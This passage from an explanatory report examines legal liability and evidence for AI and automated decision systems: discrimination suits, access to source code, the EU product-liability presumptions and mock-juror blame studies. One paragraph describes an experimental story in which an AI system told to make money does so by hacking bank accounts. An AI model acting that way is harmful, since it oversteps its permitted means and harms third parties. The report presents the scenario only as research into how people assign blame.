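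In discrimination lawsuits only, the law also requires courts to decide how much the developer and the deployer were each at fault. A developer is liable only if the software materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Suppose a developer sells a program for ranking warehouse applicants and an employer uses it to choose managers. If the program discriminates, the employer will probably be liable alone. If the employer had used it for warehouse jobs, the court would have to compare how the developer trained and tested the program with the employer's choices, such as ignoring a warning about older applicants.

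Most of the evidence for that comparison would be documents. Developers must tell deployers about known limitations and material updates, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. A developer's records must include version identifiers and change logs. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The records may therefore help claimants more than the notices will, though claimants still have to obtain the records.

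Only the attorney general can enforce the duty to provide a notice, so nobody can sue over a missing or useless one. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed before taking action. People can still bring claims under existing law, and using automated software is not a defence to them.

### What a person can prove with the reasons

A list of reasons helps most when one of them is false. If the lender's letter cites a missed payment and the applicant has the receipt, she can prove the error without an expert. She can also use a missing or evasive letter to prove a breach of the duty to explain, but that may not help her much. To recover the value of a lost loan, she would generally have to show that a proper process would have produced a different decision, which she cannot do with a letter that lists two accurate facts.

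Discrimination is harder still to detect, because each reason can be accurate and look lawful. A lender might refuse people for short employment histories, which can affect mothers more because some have taken time out of work, but one woman can't see that pattern from her own letter. American law often allows claims of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Claimants show the disadvantage by comparing outcomes between groups. If software passes 30% of applicants under 40 and 18% of older ones, a claimant who can get the outcomes for both groups can show the disparity without looking inside the model.

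In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in 2022, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, alleged that State Farm's automated fraud screening subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny and delay. Her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, in which Black homeowners reported more paperwork and more contacts with staff before they were paid. A survey can show that customers had different experiences, but not whether software caused the difference. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed some of the legal claims but let one for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act proceed. The judge decided only that the allegation was plausible, and no court appears to have decided since whether it is true.

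*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The rulings have not established that the software discriminates, and Cen and colleagues describe the case as ongoing in 2026.

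Mobley's rejections alone could not prove that it does, since he may have applied for jobs that attracted hundreds of people. Data on everyone who applied would be far stronger evidence. A claimant must also normally identify the practice that causes the disparity, which could require explaining the model. But under Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An employer who insists that its model cannot be broken down into parts may therefore be supporting the claimant's argument. The employer could still try to justify the process as necessary for the job, and would probably then want an explanation more than the claimant does.

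*Lokken v. UnitedHealth* arose from a contract. In 2023, the families of deceased patients sued the insurer over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, those figures imply about 20 appeals and 18 successes. The program's error rate can't be inferred from these appeals, because the people who appealed may have had the strongest cases. But if so few people appeal, a program could be wrong very often without the insurer paying for many of its mistakes.

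In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota ruled that federal Medicare law displaced most of the families' claims, but let the claims for breach of contract and of good faith continue. The policy documents described decisions by clinical staff and physicians. If the families can prove that the program effectively made those decisions, they may be able to show a breach without explaining any of its estimates. Cen and colleagues list this case as ongoing too.

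### When a human made the final decision

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions. Workday similarly says that employers, not its software, decide whom to hire. This human-in-the-loop defence can break the chain of causation, because a system's output was not a but-for cause if an independent human would have reached the same result without it. It can also help a company resist disclosure, since a court has less reason to order access to software that played only a minor role. Under some laws, a human's involvement also removes the duty to explain the decision.

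| Rule | What the person can learn | Effect of a human decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Removes the right if the human really decides, but not if the human draws strongly on an automated score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None, if the decision was based on the system's output |
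| US credit rules | The principal reasons for a refusal | None |
| Colorado, from 2027 | The system's role and, under the draft rules, the principal reasons | Removes the duty only if the output did not materially influence the decision |
| California, from 2027 | How the system processed their data, its output and how the business used it | Removes the duty if the human's involvement meets a three-part test |

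According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's test is whether the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every recommendation would fail it. Colorado lets a person request a meaningful review after an adverse decision, and its definition of that review requires more. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, so the deployer has to explain the model to its own employee.

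The defence is weakest when the software rejected people before any human saw their applications. In *Mobley*, a rejection sent in the middle of the night made it plausible that nobody had read the application. Judge Lin also reasoned that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, even though the employers had delegated the task.

Cases where a human did look are harder to judge, because a person who makes the final decision can still depend heavily on what the software shows. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, which Cen and colleagues discuss, immigration authorities said that a program called Chinook only displayed information to the officers who decided on visas. But Chinook could display a risk score produced by another system, and one feature let officers choose from ready-made reasons for refusal.

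Records of the review can settle some of these disputes. Suppose an employer's staff confirmed 990 of 1,000 automated rejections, spending 20 seconds on each. The time stamps are good evidence that they did not study the applications. The 99% agreement is weaker evidence, because careful reviewers would also agree with a very accurate system. A better test would be to give similar reviewers the same files with the scores hidden or altered and see how often the decisions changed. That would measure the software's influence without anyone having to explain its scores.

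Colorado's draft rules would shift the burden of proof instead. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the rules would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if, for example, it scored or ranked the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer could rebut this with evidence that the human exercised independent judgement or relied on other documented factors. Crenshaw wants the presumption narrowed to match the statute. The presumption would cover some decisions in which the human and the software agreed independently. But the deployer can record how its staff reach their decisions, whereas a rejected applicant cannot see the process.

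### Whose knowledge was behind the decision?

Some legal questions concern what a party knew or intended, and these are harder to answer when software acts without a human. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) describes the leading case, from Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, used an automated program to trade cryptocurrencies on a platform run by Quoine. Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its software, which stopped generating new orders, so the market wrongly appeared to have dried up. B2C2's program fell back on a fail-safe price and sold at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

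Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other side had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 had known of a mistake at the time, since the program traded by itself. The trial judge held in 2019 that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, not that of whoever had switched the program on. The programmer had given sensible reasons for the fail-safe price, which was meant to keep the program running and limit the firm's risk in unusual conditions. B2C2 won. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2020 and widened the inquiry to what the programmer knew up to the time of the trade.

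The rule suited that program because the program was deterministic in the judge's sense, meaning that it did only what its programmer had told it to do. The programmer had chosen the fail-safe price and could explain the choice in court. A learned trading model, with code and training data from many people, might produce an equally strange price that none of them had chosen. If the court asked only what the model's programmers knew about such trades, it might find that they knew nothing, and a firm could avoid a finding of knowledge by knowing less about its own system. The Court of Appeal's longer time frame helps a little, because developers may learn about odd behaviour from testing and monitoring before the disputed trade.

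Lord Mance, who dissented in the appeal, asked whether a reasonable and honest trader, looking at the price and the state of the market, would have concluded that some fundamental error had occurred. This test does not depend on the programmer's state of mind, so a court could use market records to apply it to a learned model as easily as to a conventional program. But it could treat a firm as knowing something that nobody there knew.

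Discrimination law already offers a similar choice. A claim of intentional discrimination needs evidence of intent, and Mobley's failed at the first stage for lack of it. Disparate impact claims depend on effects, so his survived even though nobody had yet explained how the software ranked him. But an employer can justify a practice that has a disparate impact if it is necessary for the job. That defence would not excuse deliberately rejecting applicants because of their race.

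## Who has to produce the evidence?

A claimant who bases her case on a program's effects still needs data about those effects, and the company she is suing usually has it. The claimants in *Mobley v. Workday* had trouble getting this data for reasons unrelated to the software's complexity. They asked for Workday's own bias tests, but according to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted the company's statement that it had no evaluation data. Workday withheld internal audits as confidential legal work, and said that the records of who had applied belonged to the employers, although they were stored on Workday's servers.

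Secrecy and complexity can both leave a claimant without an explanation, but a court can address secrecy by ordering the system's owner to hand over files, letting an expert test the system, or, if the owner refuses, assuming that the withheld evidence would hurt the owner's case.

### Asking for files you have not seen

Cen and colleagues studied 13 cases or groups of cases about automated systems. They started with cases they already knew, a casebook, and news reports, then followed the citations. They also searched legal databases with AI tools, because many disputes over access are recorded in procedural orders that are hard to find. They coded each case for ten features, such as whether a company had claimed trade secrecy. The cases show which arguments recur, but because they are prominent ones, they can't show how often claimants fail for lack of evidence.

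Companies argue that the claimant has not shown why she needs the material, and that they have good reasons to withhold it even if she does. Together, these arguments can prevent her from getting it, because she cannot say what the material would prove until she has seen it, and the court will not order the company to produce it until she can. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

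Crime laboratories use a program called TrueAllele when a DNA sample is very small or mixes DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the laboratory data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. The program's owner, Cybergenetics, keeps the source code secret.

California prosecutors used TrueAllele against Martell Chubbs, whom they had charged with a 1977 murder. An earlier laboratory had estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have the DNA profile that matched his. Cybergenetics reported that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. These are different statistics, but the gap was large enough that his lawyer wanted to see the code. The trial judge ordered the prosecution to produce it and excluded the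 TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused.

In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal overturned the order to produce the code. The court required a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary, and found the defence's statements too vague. The defence expert had said that a proper check required the code, but not how he would use it. The defence also had manuals, patents and published articles, and the court took the defence lawyer's understanding of the method as a sign that she did not need the code.

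A description of a method is not enough to determine what a particular program will calculate. Cybergenetics (2022) lists results from other methods on the Chubbs data, and these results range from 10,000 to about 1.2 quintillion. The results from two versions of one program, LikeLTD, differ by a factor of about 1,700. All the results count against Chubbs, so access to the code might not have helped him. He pleaded no contest in 2016.

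The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, ruled the other way in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. Its developer, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert read the code under video surveillance and take handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million fine for breaching the agreement. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

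The judges held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code, test records, bug reports and change logs, under an order that keeps them confidential. Pickett could show that need because his expert, Nathaniel Adams, had examined two similar programs. One was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. Its code silently dropped some locations on the genome from the calculation, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

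In a simplified example, three locations give likelihood ratios of 10, 20 and 0.5. The overall ratio is roughly their product, which is 100. A program that drops the last location reports 200, and nobody reading a description of the method would know.

The prosecution reasonably replied that laboratories can find errors by testing a program without reading its code. The judges accepted that testing had first revealed the errors in STRmix, the other program that Adams had examined. STRmix (2021) disputes some of what outside groups told the court about the program. FST is the better example for the defence, because its validation studies had missed the problem. The TrueAllele studies were also less independent than they looked. Cybergenetics or law enforcement had taken part in 35 of the 36, and Perlin had written six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals.

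Courts have mostly followed *Chubbs*. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele cases in which the defence sought the source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The outcome depended little on whether the court judged scientific evidence by its general acceptance among scientists or by a broader set of reliability factors. The three orders for disclosure, including the one in *Pickett*, are among the more recent decisions. In each of the three cases, the defence could cite errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

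The 21 refusals are weaker evidence that the code was unnecessary than 21 independent judgements would be, because many courts had relied on a 2012 decision that itself relied on two studies involving Perlin. The New Jersey judges described the earlier rulings as a "house of cards" for this reason. These were also criminal cases, and American civil claimants generally have broader discovery rights, so the refusal rate may not apply to a suit over a van. The dispute over access continued after *Pickett*. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the state asked the court to reconsider, and Cen and colleagues say that the two sides then fought over the format and terms of disclosure.

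People wrote TrueAllele's code, so an expert with enough time can read it. But a claimant who wins access to "the source code" of a driving network could still lack the weights, which she needs to rerun the network on the crash data. Adams wanted to run TrueAllele as well as read it, and for a neural network, running it is more important than reading its code.

### When a machine's output is the evidence

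The party that offers a program's output as evidence might have to prove that the program is reliable. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, reliably applied. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule covers an expert who relies on AI, but does not clearly cover AI output offered without an expert. For instance, a technician might print a face-recognition match without knowing how the system works.

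The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to that printout. In May 2026, after a public consultation, the committee revised the rule for further study instead of sending it forward. Critics had called the term "machine-generated" too broad and disagreed about whether an expert should always be required. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant and that the committee planned a small conference on it for autumn 2026. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* adds that the committee's parent body also declined to act in June. The rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

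The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". A strict judge could read this as requiring the expert to explain the model's inner workings, which would exclude evidence from most deep networks, while a more lenient judge could accept an explanation of how the system was built and how often it is wrong. The lenient reading seems more workable, and the draft also allows other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. The rule would probably matter little in the van case, because both sides would present their simulations through experts, whose testimony Rule 702 already covers.

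### Replacing one kind of access with another

Disputes over access often become all-or-nothing fights over the model. Cen and colleagues list seven things that a company typically has and a claimant lacks. The injured cyclist could use all of them:

| Kind of access | What the cyclist could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model | Rerun the van's network on the recorded scene |
| Data | Count the training images of cyclists at dusk |
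| Documentation | Show that the maker knew about the higher error rate at dusk |
| Logs | Establish what the van detected, and when |
| Expertise | Ask for the right files and challenge the maker's expert |
| Computing power | Run thousands of simulated crashes, or retrain the network |
| Infrastructure | Use the maker's simulator and test tools instead of building her own |

One kind of access can often replace another. If the maker will not release the weights, it could run her expert's test scenes in a secure room and hand over the results. In *Lokken*, the court refused the families the source code and data behind nH Predict but granted their other requests, including documents about how the program worked and what it was for.

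Having an expert examine the software in place of the people it affects has limits, as the Houston teachers found. Their expert saw far more of the software than any teacher could, but could not reproduce a single score. The software calculated all the scores together, so checking one teacher's score required test data on other teachers' pupils across the district and the state.

Cen and colleagues turn this idea into a three-part test for judges.

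First, the judge compares what each side has under the seven headings. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her case, or if she could not prove it even with everything the company has. This step separates evidence that is secret from a system that is too complex to explain. Access to the weights would help the cyclist if she wanted to rerun the network to see how often it misses cyclists, but not if her case depended on explaining why it computed "road sign" and the maker's own engineers could not explain that. Some of the circularity remains, because the judge has to predict what the company's files would prove before seeing them.

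Next, the judge compares the request with a baseline, the minimum access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of her claim. The request passes if

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access herself. The risk is the company's possible loss from disclosure, multiplied by its probability. Suppose the baseline is a supervised rerun of the crash, which would cost the cyclist $300,000 to replicate and would expose the maker to an expected loss of $10,000. The ratio of benefit to risk is 30. A copy of the weights might cost $20 million to replicate, with a 5% chance of a leak that costs the maker $40 million. The expected loss is then $2 million and the ratio is 10, which is below the baseline's 30, so she would not get the weights. She could still get the rerun, because a request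 for the baseline always passes.

The company can propose an alternative, such as a neutral expert or a secure test room, if it would serve the claimant's purpose equally well and the ratio would be no lower. It can also keep its secret and accept an adverse inference, where the court may assume the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case. Confidentiality is not a separate ground for refusal, because the judge has already counted it as a risk.

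The ratio is the weak point because the cost of replicating a file is a poor measure of its value as evidence. A huge training dataset would score highly even if it added almost nothing to the case. The estimate of risk would also come mostly from the company. Judges may do better to use the baseline and the search for substitutes without the arithmetic.

### Secrets, privacy and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to resist disclosing source code. Perlin said that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele, that licences started at $60,000, and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. Anyone with the source code could copy TrueAllele. A protective order reduces this risk by limiting who sees the code and punishing leaks, and Pickett's lawyers proposed to exclude experts with an interest in competing products. But an expert who has read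 the code will still remember it, and in a small field she may later advise a rival.

Privacy objections to producing evidence concern people who are not in court. In their copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, newspapers wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep records it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased, and those users had good reason to object. The parties later agreed to end most of this requirement, and in December the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised records. A sample like this protects users better than full disclosure would, and it is probably large enough to show how often ChatGPT copied the articles.

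The argument that evidence would cost too much to produce is strongest when the claim is small. A million-dollar search is hard to justify in a lawsuit over a broken leg, and the federal rules limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case. But the party that designed the record system also estimates the cost of searching it. Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and state auditors who reviewed more than 22,000 of its findings concluded that 93% involved no fraud. In one of the lawsuits that followed, the state agency estimated that having lawyers check contractors' emails would cost $1.5 million. It also proposed to copy claimants' files by printing them screen by screen and scanning the pages, though opposing lawyers said a single database query could export the same data. The judge would not settle that point without technical advice, but rejected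 cost as a reason to withhold the records.

Sometimes a company says the evidence does not exist. That may be true, and a complete lack of testing can help prove carelessness. Idaho's officials, for example, had never checked the accuracy of the formula that set disabled people's care budgets. But a court should be slow to trust such a claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, a company witness testified that Meta could find no record of what it had downloaded from a library of pirated books. Meta later produced a former employee's download logs.

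### When the records are gone

An adverse inference is the usual remedy for destroyed evidence, but American federal courts restrict it for electronic data. A judge may tell the jury to assume that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the data. If the loss was careless, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the damage to the other side's case. Judge Bloom made a similar distinction about Tesla's missing crash data. The duty to preserve data begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit, so a company that deletes its logs every week may have done nothing wrong.

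Routine deletion can still defeat a claim. Canada's immigration department deleted the spreadsheets that its Chinook program generated every day. The judge in *Mehrara* said this might not be best practice but ordered no change. In the newspapers' case, after the claimants' lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided, their programs and results on one machine were erased, and each side blamed the other. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the file names and folders that made it useful.

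In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission proposed a stricter rule. Hannes Snellman's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2020) summarises the proposal, under which technology should carry logging equipment. If the log is missing or the company withholds it, the court should treat whatever the log would have shown as proved. The rule would apply regardless of intent, so it would penalise a company whose hard drive failed, but the company is the party that can keep a backup.

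The EU's AI Act adopted the logging duty but not that consequence. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require the logs to contain reasons, so they may show that a recruitment program rejected someone at 1:50 a.m. but not why. Six months is also short, because many claimants have years to sue. The duty will not apply to systems used in hiring or credit until December 2027, and it does not apply directly to cars and vans, which have separate rules on data recorders.

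### What a European court will presume

The new EU Product Liability Directive does more to shift the burden of proof. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a recent correction to the text settled that it applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones. Claimants still do not have to prove fault. The Directive now expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and Covington (2025) adds that it covers psychological harm.

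Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Plausibility should be easier to show than the particular need the court demanded in *Chubbs*. The cyclist could probably show it with a police report, her medical records and a video of the van failing to slow down.

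Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut. Suppose the van went on sale in the EU in 2027:

| What the court presumes | What the cyclist has to show | How it might apply to the van |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The maker withholds its dusk tests |
| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The van fails a legal requirement on detecting cyclists |
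| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Arguable, because an unlit cyclist at dusk is hard to see |
| Causation | The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The network often misses cyclists, and the van hit one |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | She can't explain the wrong label, but the tests suggest a defect |

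The last presumption is most clearly aimed at opaque systems. Under the Directive's preamble, proof is excessively difficult if, for example, the claimant could establish the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She does not have to explain why the system is so hard to understand either. The cyclist would point to the error rate of one in 40 at dusk, 50 times the daytime rate, and to the log showing the late change of label. A court could then presume that the network was defective and that the defect caused the crash.

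The maker could try to show that the van would have hit her even with the right label, but the log and the van's stopping distance make that difficult. Most member states would also let it argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the van, but its own tests had discovered it. The delivery company's delay in installing the update would not reduce what the maker owes her, although her missing lights might.

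The presumption may be least useful to claimants with the least evidence. With the dusk tests, the cyclist might be able to prove the defect in the ordinary way, and the maker could argue that her difficulty was not excessive. Without any tests, she would have only one crash and a wrong label, which may not be enough to show that a defect is likely. The presumption's effect also depends on the national standard of proof. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so a rule that requires only likelihood is a large concession to claimants. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the same rule may add little there.

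A company that keeps no logs cannot be ordered to disclose them. The preamble provides a partial remedy. Under it, a product without legally required logging equipment counts as breaking a safety rule and is therefore presumed defective. If no law requires logging, the claimant has to rely on the other presumptions.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many have been slow. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption around the start of the year. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) described progress in France, Germany, Italy and Spain in January as fragmented, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many states were still not making progress by June. The delay matters because claimants cannot enforce a directive directly against a private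 company. Until a state acts, its judges can only interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

The Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan or a lost job. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused a system's output. The cyclist would struggle to prove that link if she argued in negligence that more training images would have corrected the label. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

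People who suspect discrimination can rely on an older rule. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not tell how their employer had set their wages. The EU's Court of Justice held that when a pay system is this opaque and women show that they earn less than men on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A rejected job applicant could make a similar argument about a ranking program if she could get the figures for other applicants. The refused borrower with no discrimination claim has no comparable EU presumption to help her show that the lender's carelessness caused the refusal.

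## Whom do jurors blame when an AI system causes harm?

When an American jury divides fault in percentages, it cannot assign a share to the AI system, because the system is not a legal person and cannot be sued or pay compensation. Jurors who think the system was at fault have to assign its share to another party.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how mock jurors assign blame when generative AI is involved in harm. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. After a short lesson on carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company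 that deployed the system and the system itself.

About 36% of participants assigned the AI system some fault in at least one accident, as did 25% of all answers. The rate was 37 to 40% for the manuscript and lost data accidents, whose descriptions included a causal role for the company, and 10 to 16% for the other two, whose descriptions did not. Some participants may therefore have been blaming the company through its product. One gave the system a smaller share because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Participants' ratings of how well AI systems can plan or feel were only weakly related to the fault they assigned (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11), so blaming the machine had little to do with seeing it as a person.

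People can blame the machine more than the person using it. The first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used a story in which a user asked an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the system more severely than the user on every measure, including causation, blame and foreseeability. But the story didn't include a company, and participants might have assigned some of that blame to a developer if they had been able to choose one.

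### Where the machine's share goes

In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the AI system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Three participants had given identical first answers about the leaked manuscript, but their second answers differed:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
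| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the machine's whole share of fault to the company. Participant C moved the machine's whole share and part of the company's to the victim and the user. Participant B is the difficult case, because the victim and the user ended up with more fault, but only because B increased their shares and the company's by the same proportion.

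Whether B shifted blame onto the victim depends on what should have happened to the 15%. If the system is like an employee, the company should take the full 15%. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%, and the court added the two shares. By that standard, in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the machine (73%), some of its share went to the wrong party: to the victim in 23, the user in 31 and both in 17. If the system is instead like a bankrupt wrongdoer, American courts usually divide its share in proportion to everyone else's, as B did. By that standard, only 26 of 95 answers (27%) shifted blame to the victim or the user.

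The higher figure better indicates who would lose money if the law held companies liable for their systems, while the lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame to the victim or the user when they can't blame the machine. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some people would probably have changed their numbers even with the AI system still on the list, and no group repeated the task that way.

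If the manuscript's author lost $100,000, participant C's second answer would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000. If each defendant paid only its own share, the company would pay $30,000 under that answer, compared with $55,000 under participant A's.

### Would jurors bend the numbers?

Some American rules have thresholds where a small change in fault greatly changes the payment. Contributory negligence gives nothing to a victim with any fault, and a milder version gives nothing to a victim with 50% or more of the fault. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, while a milder version allows this only against a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. A juror who knows the rule could adjust the percentages of fault to help the victim.

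In the third phase, two-thirds of the participants learned one of these four rules, and the rest learned only rules without a threshold. An on-screen calculator converted everyone's percentages into dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers from participants who had learned about a threshold crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a clear effect alone, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

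Participants who did cross the threshold rarely admitted why. One cut the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that the company had promised the user the data would be safe, which the description did not mention.

This was a weak test of some of the rules. For contributory negligence, only 23% of answers started in the range the researchers had chosen as suitable for detecting a shift. Real verdicts suggest a stronger effect. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where doing so would eliminate the award. But those states may differ in other ways.

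Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had shifted the machine's share of the blame to a user with no money. The rule would not help victims to whom jurors had assigned that share.

### Does an explanation change the blame?

Every participant in that experiment read the same account of what the AI system did, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have changed their answers. In theory, an explanation might change them for the worse. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argued that a system which seems to give reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame, drawing attention away from its developers. They also feared that explanations could shift responsibility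 to the people the system judges, by suggesting that they had control over the result. A letter telling the refused borrower that she would have got the loan with fewer late payments could have that effect.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments on how the reason given for an AI system's decision affects blame. In the first, a system rejected Taylor, an applicant for a software developer job. Some participants read no reason for the rejection, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and others read that the system had rejected Taylor for being a woman. They rated how much blame the system, its developer and the employer using it deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. In the other two experiments, a hospital's system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient, again with no reason, a medical reason or a discriminatory one. Taylor then either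 received medication or died.

The table gives the approximate share of the variation in blame that the type of explanation accounted for, setting aside the other factors:

| Experiment | Participants | Developer | User (employer or hospital) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 209 | 17% | 8% | 1% |
| Emergency room | 406 | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Emergency room, with more versions | 538 | 7% | 1% | 0% |

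Almost all of this came from the discriminatory reasons. When the researchers pooled the three experiments, giving an ordinary explanation rather than none did not change how much participants blamed any party. Participants had noticed the explanations, because they rated the systems that gave them as more explainable. Explanations affected blame when they revealed something wrong, and people then blamed the developer most. The outcome mattered more for the hospital. Whether Taylor died accounted for 7 to 8% of the variation in how much people blamed it, although the system's decision was the same either way.

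These results are evidence against the fear that an explanation shifts blame onto the machine. They do not address the other fear, because participants did not rate how much Taylor was to blame. Each explanation was one sentence long, and participants had no reason to doubt it. In a lawsuit, the two sides might argue for days over whether an explanation was faithful, and an admission as plain as "because she is a woman" would be rare. Lima and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a different result, in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced the blame on its users.

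Whether people thought a machine could deserve blame had the strongest influence on how much they blamed it. Including participants' comments on this and on the roles of developers and users raised the share of variation explained from 3% to 44%. Those who stressed the machine's part in the decision also blamed the developer slightly more, by about a third of a point. This seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that blame moves away from the company, but Lima and colleagues used a separate scale for each party, so blaming one did not leave less for another. Nguyen and colleagues used percentages, which have to add up to 100. American juries that divide fault also use percentages, so this format is closer to the decision a jury makes.

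### Doctors who overrule the AI

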